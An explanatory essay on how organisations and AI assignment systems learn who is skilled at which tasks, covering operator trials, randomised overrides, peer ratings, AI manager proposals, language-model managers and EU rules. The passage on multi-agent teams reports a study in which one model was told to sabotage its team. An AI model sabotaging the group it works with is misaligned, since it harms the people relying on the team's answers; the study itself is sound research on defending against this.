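A more direct way to find out what people can do is to give them different tasks and record the results. The procedure by Wu and colleagues, introduced at the start, does this while the work goes on. Some versions assign each task using the best current estimates. Others use Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each person from the range that the evidence leaves plausible and favours the highest draw. Someone with a short record has a wide range, so they occasionally get a high draw and a chance to show what they can do.

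The table gives the reduction in error compared with random assignment. The ranges cover four versions of the procedure and five ways of dividing the workload.

| Who did the tasks | Number of tasks | Reduction in error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers predicting which bank customers would open a deposit | 12,357 | 4.8 to 10.7 |
| Two tumour classifiers trained at different hospitals | 2,000 | 4.3 to 8.0 |
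| Two language models answering exam questions | 217 | 2.5 to 6.2 |
| A person and a neural network labelling noisy pictures | 2,000 | 1.3 to 4.2 |
| Two classifiers predicting who would accept a coupon | 3,624 | 0.6 to 1.8 |

Each of the tumour classifiers was right about 69% of the time, so assigning cases at random gave an error rate of 31%. The procedure reduced this to about 23% while keeping workloads equal. An analyst who had all the results in advance could have reached 16%, though that estimate is somewhat optimistic. The procedure missed nearly half of the possible gain because it had to learn which classifiers were good at which cases while it was assigning the work.

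The researchers simulated the person in the fourth row by reusing answers that person had already given to 200 pictures, repeating each picture ten times. A worker receiving tasks from the system might get tired, improve or resent the assignments. The system also got the correct answer immediately after every task, thousands of times. Under those conditions it can build a useful estimate for each individual, but it can't do so for rare tasks.

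### How many upsets it takes to judge an operator

In the control-room example, operator B succeeds on 90% of upsets and operator A on 50%. A plant that does not know these rates can compare the operators' records. The table gives the rough number of upsets needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes the plant has ten upsets a year and divides them equally between the two operators.

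| True success rates | Upsets per operator | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | About 20 | 4 years |
| 90% and 80% | About 200 | 40 years |

Comparing an operator's results against an already known success rate takes roughly half as many upsets per operator. Even so, no plant will have enough upsets of its own to show that one operator succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%. If the fault occurs once in three years, even the larger difference would take more than a century to detect.

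Choosing the better operator requires less evidence than proving who is better. After five upsets each, B would have more successes than A 88% of the time and fewer 3% of the time. If A's true success rate were 80%, B would be ahead 49% of the time, behind 17% of the time, and tied otherwise. A plant can therefore use a short record to avoid choosing a much worse operator, but not to reliably pick the better of two operators with similar success rates.

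Trials also cause failures. If A handles 20 upsets, the plant can expect eight more failures than if B handled them. In the closer comparison, 200 upsets would lead to 20 more failures. A smaller difference between operators takes more of these extra failures to detect and is less useful to know. Such a trial would be hard to justify with real upsets in a chemical plant, although a plant that already divides upsets at random gets the information without additional failures.

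On a simulator, an operator can safely go through 20 upsets in a few days, although the result is still a proxy. More detailed records would also help, since how long the process stayed outside its limits is more informative than whether the operator succeeded or failed.

Pooling data lets a company learn about groups of operators. A company with 20 similar plants would have about 200 upsets a year. If operators with a certain kind of training handled half of them, the company could detect a difference between success rates of 90% and 80% in about two years, provided many different operators were involved. It would then know that the training probably helps, but still know very little about any one operator, who might have handled only five upsets in that time.

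### Learning from overrides

Overrides are another source of evidence. Comparing results after accepted and rejected recommendations can lead to the opposite of the correct conclusion, because people do not choose at random which recommendations to reject.

Suppose software recommends a person for each of 100 jobs. A manager accepts the recommendation for the 80 ordinary jobs and overrides it for the 20 hard ones, but the records don't distinguish hard jobs from ordinary ones.

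| Jobs | Success with the recommended person | Success with the manager's choice |
|---|---|---|
| 80 ordinary jobs | 95% | Not tried |
| 20 hard jobs | 50% | 70% |

The manager's overrides raised success on the hard jobs from 50% to 70%, but they seem to do harm because the company sees a 95% success rate after accepted recommendations and 70% after overrides. This selection bias can also favour the manager. If she overrides mainly to give easy jobs to her friends, the results after her overrides will look excellent.

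Randomised acceptance removes the bias:

1. The manager sees each recommendation and records whether she would override it and whom she would send instead.
2. If she agrees with the recommendation, it stands.
3. If she disagrees, the software draws lots. Half of her overrides go through, and in the other half the recommended person does the job.
4. The company compares the results of the two halves.

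Both halves now contain only jobs she wanted to change, so hard jobs are equally common in each. Detecting the difference between 50% and 70% would take about 190 attempted overrides. Ten managers who each attempt four a week would reach that number in about five weeks, so the company would soon know whether their overrides help on average. Learning whether one manager's overrides help would take almost a year. Even then, the company would have measured the manager's judgment about people, and it would still need each worker's results to find out who is skilled.

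The Chinese vending-machine experiment randomised how much freedom each worker had. It did not randomise whether each override took effect, so it was not designed to show which individual overrides were good.

Alur and colleagues study an easier case, in which physicians use recorded facts to decide when to ignore a risk score. One might ignore it for patients with high blood pressure, and another for patients over 65, so the score that works best for the first physician's remaining patients may not be best for the second's. Alur and colleagues prove that a single score can be nearly optimal for all such physicians if each follows a fairly simple rule. The guarantee weakens for a physician who rejects nearly every recommendation, and it does not cover one who overrides the score because of something that is not on record, which is how tacit expertise would appear.

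Randomised acceptance also has practical problems. A manager who loses the draw may put less effort into supporting the person she did not choose, as Senegal's tax inspectors may have done with audits they had not selected. She may also request overrides she does not need, hoping that enough will go through. Above all, an organisation cannot draw lots over an override that someone makes to prevent an accident. A control room would have to exempt these overrides, leaving it without a fair comparison for the decisions where expertise matters most. It could still record what the operator saw and have other operators replay the situation on a simulator, some following the recommendation and some the override.

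## Asking people about expertise, and how AI managers use the answers

A plant could take forty years to see enough real upsets to compare two good operators, but a manager can ask their colleagues in an afternoon. Once someone writes the answers down, an assignment system can use them like any other record. The answers' usefulness depends on how well people can judge one another's skill and what they gain by slanting their answers.

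### Peers, supervisors and the workers themselves

The wording of the question matters in peer nomination because most people are expert in only part of their job. If the bottling plant asked its electricians who was best overall, they would name Daniel, and a system using that answer would send him blown fuses too. If the plant instead asked whom they would call about a machine that stops at random but tests normal, their answers would identify the tenth of the jobs that he should get.

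Colleagues can agree about who is good and still be wrong. In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) asked experts to predict how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions, then tested them. The experts' views of one another were consistent but poorly predicted who did well. Electricians who take over each other's unfinished repairs see more direct evidence of skill, so their nominations probably deserve more trust. Nominations can still favour popular people, and two friends can agree to name each other. A plant could ignore mutual nominations, but it would lose some honest ones.

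Researchers have studied supervisors' ratings for longer. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*, found that two supervisors' ratings of the same people correlated at about 0.52, and two peers' ratings at about 0.42. If ratings follow a bell curve, two supervisors would agree on which of two workers is better about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Averaging the two supervisors' ratings would raise the reliability to about 0.68 but would not remove a prejudice they share.

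In *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance*, Bommer, Johnson and colleagues (1995) compared subjective ratings with objective results such as output and found a correlation of about 0.39. The correlation may be low because supervisors are poor judges, or because they notice things that the output figures miss. A firm cannot tell from the correlation alone which is true of its own supervisors.

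Ratings also change when decisions depend on them. Jawahar and Williams (1997) found in *Where All the Children Are Above Average* that ratings were about a third of a standard deviation higher when organisations used them for decisions such as pay than when researchers collected them for a study. A supervisor who knows that a rating will decide who works nights has a similar reason to rate some people generously.

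Self-assessment is the cheapest method and one of the least accurate. Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.29 between people's views of their abilities and their measured performance. People judged themselves more accurately on familiar, simple tasks with objective results. Packing boxes fits that description much better than handling a first serious process upset. People can also misreport their skills deliberately, claiming one to get better shifts or hiding one to avoid being called in at night.

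### Scenario tests and expert panels

A scenario test asks people to make decisions instead of describing their ability. ShadowBox, a method that the firefighter Neil Hintze devised and Gary Klein's group developed, works as follows:

1. A panel of experts goes through a difficult incident that stops at several decision points.
2. At each point, the experts rank a few options, such as what to do next or which cue to watch, and write down their reasons.
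3. A trainee goes through the same incident, also ranking the options and giving reasons.
4. The trainee then sees the panel's rankings and reasons and looks for anything they missed.

The difference between the two sets of rankings can serve as a score. *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training* (Klein and Borders, 2016) reports that military trainees' rankings moved closer to the experts' after a short course. This is evidence that people can learn to answer more like the panel, but not that those who match it best perform best at work. ShadowBox is mainly a training method, and using it to assign shifts would be a new use that needs its own test.

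Situational judgement tests, which employers use in hiring, have a similar format. McDaniel, Hartman and colleagues (2007), in *Situational Judgment Tests, Response Instructions, and Validity*, found that scores correlated at about 0.26 with job performance. The table converts the correlations into the chance of picking the better of two people, again assuming bell curves.

| Method | Correlation with performance | Chance that the higher scorer is the better performer | Easy ways to distort it |
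|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective ratings, mostly by supervisors | 0.39 | 63% | Rate friends generously |
| Self-assessment | 0.29 | 59% | Overclaim or underclaim |
| Situational judgement test | 0.26 | 58% | Learn the preferred answers |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because studies of situational judgement tests mostly measure job performance by supervisors' ratings. All three methods do better than chance, but none is good enough to settle who should handle a dangerous fault. They are more useful for deciding whom to test on a simulator first.

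Scoring operators against a panel, like scoring them against a majority, penalises anyone who notices something the others missed. A plant can reduce this problem by using incidents with known outcomes and by playing recordings of the machine alongside its readings. It also needs new incidents, because people who have taken the test will tell their colleagues what the panel preferred.

Whichever method a plant uses, it should ask for answers that it can check later. It can compare a forecast such as "Daniel would find the cause in eight out of ten of these faults" with his actual results, which it can't do with "Daniel is excellent." After a few dozen such forecasts, the plant would know whose opinions to rely on.

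### What an AI manager has on file

Most designs for AI managers assume that somebody has already done this work. The Manager Agent proposal (Masters et al., October 2025) models a workplace mathematically as a graph of tasks, a set of workers, their messages, the documents they produce and the preferences of the person in charge. Each worker's entry lists their capabilities, availability and cost. The manager can inspect, split and assign tasks and send messages, but the proposal does not explain how the capabilities get into the entry.

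Masters and colleagues tested three versions of the manager on 20 simulated workflows. The version that assigned everything at the start from skill descriptions scored 0.50 for achieving goals, compared with 0.31 for one that reasoned at each step and 0.14 for one that acted at random. It kept to constraints less well than the step-by-step version, scoring 0.48 against 0.59. These results compare planning styles. Researchers would have to give the manager some wrong skill descriptions to learn how much such errors hurt performance.

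The same paper warns that an AI manager may learn from past data to give one group the tasks that build skills and another the tedious ones. It suggests building fairness into the manager's objective and protecting privacy with differential privacy, which adds noise to data so that an analyst can learn about a team but not about any one member. A company could use this to find out whether training works, but not to decide whom to send to a fault, because that requires an estimate for each person.

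*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) treats a person as something an AI system can call on, much as it calls a calculator or a search engine. The system breaks a job into steps and asks the person for help when a step needs their judgment, private information or permission. It builds a profile of the person from their own answers to eight multiple-choice questions, three on capabilities, three on information and two on authority. In the travel version, someone who picks the top answer on planning skill claims to handle visas, insurance and bookings about as well as a professional agent.

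Thirty-two people aged 21 to 35 tried the system, half of them planning trips and half writing story outlines. Each did one task with it and a similar one with an ordinary AI assistant that used the same model, GPT-4o.

| Measure | Ordinary assistant | Human Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 73% | 87% |
| Story quality, scored by a language model | 59 | 68 |
| Share of comparisons won, judged by 20 people | 37% | 61% |

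The gains are large for such a small change in the software, but they do not show that the profiles were accurate. Participants credited the step-by-step guidance, which might have helped as much with a blank profile. The main results also do not compare the self-ratings with what people could do. The system chose only between itself and the one person present, so it never had to choose between two people.

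Self-assessment suits some of the eight questions better than others. People are the best source on their own budgets, tastes and willingness to share data, which matter a great deal in trip planning. They are much less reliable on whether their judgments are "usually accurate", a phrase included in another answer on the form. A plant that copied the questionnaire could reasonably trust operators about which shifts they can work, but not about how they would handle an upset.

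### Credentials instead of a single score

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal from February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues point out that a person or AI agent can inflate a simple performance history by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. They propose replacing a single reputation score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a specific skill or domain. For example, someone who needs a legal document translated would look for a credential in legal translation from a respected issuer.

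For operators A and B in the control-room example, this would be a clear improvement. A would hold a credential for routine operation and B one for upsets, and the plant would no longer rank them on a mixture of the two. But the issuer would still have to decide whether B deserves the credential, using outcomes, a simulator test or an opinion, each with the limits already described. An issuer who charges for credentials also has a reason to be lenient.

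Tomašev and colleagues also suggest a transparency score that rewards clear and sound explanations, and this could work against tacit expertise. The score makes sense for an AI agent whose actions a person needs to audit. If it were applied to people, Daniel, who finds the fault and says that the line sounded wrong, would score lower than a colleague who fluently explains a wrong diagnosis.

The proposal also gives trusted workers more freedom and puts others under spending limits and mandatory oversight. A skilled newcomer could then stay on small tasks for a long time, because the work that would demonstrate their skill is reserved for people who have already shown theirs. The paper lists preserving human skills among a system's possible goals, which would be a reason to make exceptions. The paper presents a design and reports no experiment, so it is unknown how often such a system would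 misjudge people.

### Language models that choose who does a task

A language model with accurate information about each worker's skill still has to weigh other factors. Collins, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work*, asked 800 people and 21 language models to act as managers and assign each task to either a human worker or an AI system. The managers were told how much more accurate one was than the other and how much the human would enjoy the task compared with their usual work, on a scale from −100 to 100.

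The researchers fitted the choices with the formula

$$\Pr(\text{assign human}) = \sigma\big(\beta_0 + \beta_{\text{acc}}(x_h - x_{AI}) + \beta_{\text{enj}}\,\rho_h\big),$$

where $x_h$ and $x_{AI}$ are the two workers' accuracy, $\rho_h$ is the human's enjoyment and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The ratio $\beta_{\text{acc}}/\beta_{\text{enj}}$ is the number of points of enjoyment that make up for one point of accuracy.

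For the 200 people who were not told how important the tasks were, the ratio was about 3.5, so if the human was ten points less accurate than the AI, about 35 extra points of enjoyment would make up for it. People gave more weight to sparing a worker an unpleasant task than to offering a pleasant one. For the other 600, who saw tasks labelled by importance, the ratio rose from 3.0 at low stakes to 4.0 at medium and 6.1 at high stakes.

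The models shifted in the same direction as people, but much further. At low stakes, 17 of the 21 models gave enjoyment more weight than people did, and at high stakes 19 gave it less. Five never chose the less accurate worker at high stakes, however much the human would have enjoyed the task. A company that switched models could therefore change who gets the pleasant work without deciding to.

Collins and colleagues supplied the accuracy figures, so the experiment did not test whether people or models can estimate skill. They acknowledge that such figures are often unknown in real work. This matters most for the models that follow accuracy strictly. If such a model were given the control-room operators' success rates on routine work as their accuracy figures, it would assign every upset to A, while a manager who gave those figures less weight would assign at least some to B.

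### Teams of models that know who the expert is

An organisation might let several models discuss and make the decision. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a team makes good use of a member with more expertise. The experts were also models, so the experiment did not test how models use an experienced person's expertise.

In one set of tasks, a team of four models ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the moon or a fire at sea, or ranked four candidates in a student election. The researchers made one model the expert by giving it the relevant information. The team discussed each task for four rounds, and the majority answer became the team's answer. The table shows how much larger the team's error was than the expert's when working alone.

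| Task | Team not told who the expert was | Team told |
|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | 79% | 82% |
| Fire at sea | 56% | 59% |
| Student election | 99% | 74% |

Telling the team who the expert was made little difference on the first two tasks, so identifying the expert was not the main difficulty. The transcripts suggest that the problem was compromise. If the expert wanted an item low on the list and the others wanted it high, someone would propose a place in the middle. Teams that compromised more did worse on the moon and election tasks, and teams whose members deferred to the expert did better. Larger teams also did worse compared with the expert. When the researchers split the information among several members and told the team who knew what, the extra error ranged from 17% to 110%.

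These tasks used two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, which were already old when the paper appeared. The second set of tests used stronger models, including GPT-5, on exam questions, and the results were better than they appear in the paper's summary. The summary's shortfall of 6% to 41% is for teams that were not told which member was the expert, measured against an ideal that picks a member with the right answer whenever there is one. For teams that were told, the published scores imply a shortfall of 4% to 24%, and these teams beat the best single model on four of the five exams. However, the researchers chose the expert for each question by checking which model had done best on it, and no manager has that information in advance.

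Compromise did help protect the teams from sabotage. When the researchers told one member to sabotage the team, the results hardly got worse. Giving every opinion similar weight makes a team harder for a saboteur to mislead, but also harder for an expert to teach, and an organisation has to trade one against the other unless it knows whose opinion to trust. When assigning work, it is probably safer to decide beforehand how much weight an expert's judgment gets than to leave that to a discussion. Human teams do better on this kind of task. Pappu and colleagues cite earlier research in which human teams matched their best member once they knew who it was.

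### Giving an opinion a weight

A simple way to fix the weight is to treat an opinion as if it were a short record. If a supervisor thinks that an operator would succeed on a share $p$ of upsets, and the plant counts this opinion as worth $m$ upsets, the estimate after $s$ successes in $n$ real upsets is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{mp + s}{m + n}.$$

The plant can set $m$ from how far the supervisor's earlier forecasts missed. For a forecast of 80%, the opinion counts as much as about four observed upsets if the typical miss is 20 percentage points, and about 16 if it is ten points. If the opinion counts as four upsets and the operator then succeeds on two out of four, the estimate falls from 80% to 65%. If the operator instead succeeds on 18 out of 20, the estimate is 88% and the opinion hardly matters.

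The system should also track how uncertain each estimate is. Two operators may both have an estimate of 70%, one based on 40 upsets and the other on four. The margin is about seven points either way for the first operator and about 23 for the second. On a simulator, where the aim is to learn, it would be sensible to choose the second operator, who might be as good as 93%. In a real emergency, where the aim is to avoid disaster, it would be sensible to choose the first, who is unlikely to be much worse than 63%.

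Wider uncertainty has drawbacks. Trials cause failures, and giving hard cases to people with short records can look unfair to a colleague with a long, decent record who loses the interesting work. A wide margin is also not evidence of skill, since the operator may be excellent or terrible. A manager who treats the upper end as a prediction will be disappointed about as often as pleased.

### Keeping someone free

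Knowing that B is best at handling upsets does not help if B is busy when one starts. Suppose B cannot leave a routine task halfway and is busy for a share $u$ of the time, and A handles any upset that starts while B is busy. With ten upsets, the expected number of failures is $1 + 4u$, which is 4.6 if B is busy 90% of the time and 3 if B is busy half the time.

Preventing those 1.6 failures takes 40% of B's working time, so it makes sense only when failures are expensive or B can use the spare time for something else. If B spent it on work that is easy to put down, such as checking instruments or training colleagues, much less working time would be lost. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a related arrangement for contracts, in which a named backup takes over automatically if the first worker misses a checkpoint.

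A system that records only activity can't distinguish standby from idleness, so the plant has to tell the software that B is on standby. The standby post is also attractive because it is quiet. If a supervisor can award it without giving evidence, it may go to a friend, and A will get less of the practice needed for when B is away.

### Overrides with a reason

An override lets a supervisor use what she knows without turning it into a score. In the Peru experiment, managers matched complex cases to experienced analysts and the software did not, which gives some reason to allow overrides. The supervisor should record who she sent, who the software chose, and why she disagreed.

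The list of reasons for an override needs to include "I can't say why". If the form accepts only reasons such as "certified" or "available sooner", a supervisor with a sound hunch will pick whichever comes closest, and the record will be false. Some hospitals have solved a similar problem by accepting a nurse's worry as grounds for a call. Over time, the plant can check whether unexplained overrides turn out better or worse than explained ones.

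The main drawback of overrides is favouritism. Requiring a written reason does little to prevent it, because people can find a respectable reason for almost any choice. Patterns across overrides are more informative. If one member of a team of ten benefits from 16 of 40 overrides, somebody should look at the results, because that team member may be the supervisor's friend or the only one who can fix the machine.

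Recorded reasons are also a form of surveillance. A supervisor may move someone to a lighter job because of an illness or a divorce, and an honest note would put that in a database other managers can read. A category such as "personal, discussed with the worker" keeps the detail out but makes the override harder to check. Recording conversations or control-room sound to find out who helps whom might reveal expertise that no form would, but people who know the company is listening may stop asking each other for help.

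### Swapping and refusing

Workers who are allowed to trade jobs can correct assignments themselves. Their trades are also useful evidence of expertise because a trade, unlike naming a colleague in a survey, requires giving something up. An electrician who repeatedly takes two of Daniel's routine jobs in exchange for giving him one intermittent fault shows what she thinks of his skill. A plant that recorded trades by type of job would get ongoing peer nominations without surveying anyone.

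People also swap jobs for other reasons. Senior people can push unpleasant jobs onto juniors who are afraid to refuse. To detect this, the plant could look for people who give away one kind of job and never take it back, then privately ask those who receive it. Swaps may also leave an expert with every difficult job and the worst numbers in the plant. Giving difficult jobs more weight in people's records would help with this.

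Refusal is a stronger right, and its limits should depend on the worker's reason. A worker who thinks a job is unsafe or beyond their skill should be able to refuse it without limit or penalty, because nobody else may have noticed the danger. A worker who would just prefer a different job could have a few refusals a week, so that quick choosers don't leave all the poor jobs to others. Some people will describe a preference as a safety concern if safety refusals are unlimited. But penalising those refusals will lead people to accept jobs they can't do, and a low acceptance rate will keep counting against workers who know their limits.

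### What EU law requires

Two EU laws cover parts of this, and as of 5 December 2026 neither is fully in effect. The Platform Work Directive applies to people who get work through apps. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), it gives them the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions, and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. These rights would let a courier question why the app stopped offering good orders, but they do not include a general right to refuse a job.

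Only four member states met the 2 December 2026 deadline for writing the directive into national law (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*). Three of them are Italy, Slovakia and Estonia (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*), and the fourth appears to be Lithuania (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). About 43 million people in the EU work through apps. Those in the other 23 countries will generally have to wait for national laws before they can use the new rights against a private company.

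The AI Act covers ordinary workplaces too. For assignment systems in its high-risk category, it sets duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard or reverse its output. The duties have not changed, but a regulation adopted this year postponed their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026).

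Since February 2025, the Act has barred employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. A plant may still ask an operator whether a task worries her, but it generally may not use software to infer this from her face.
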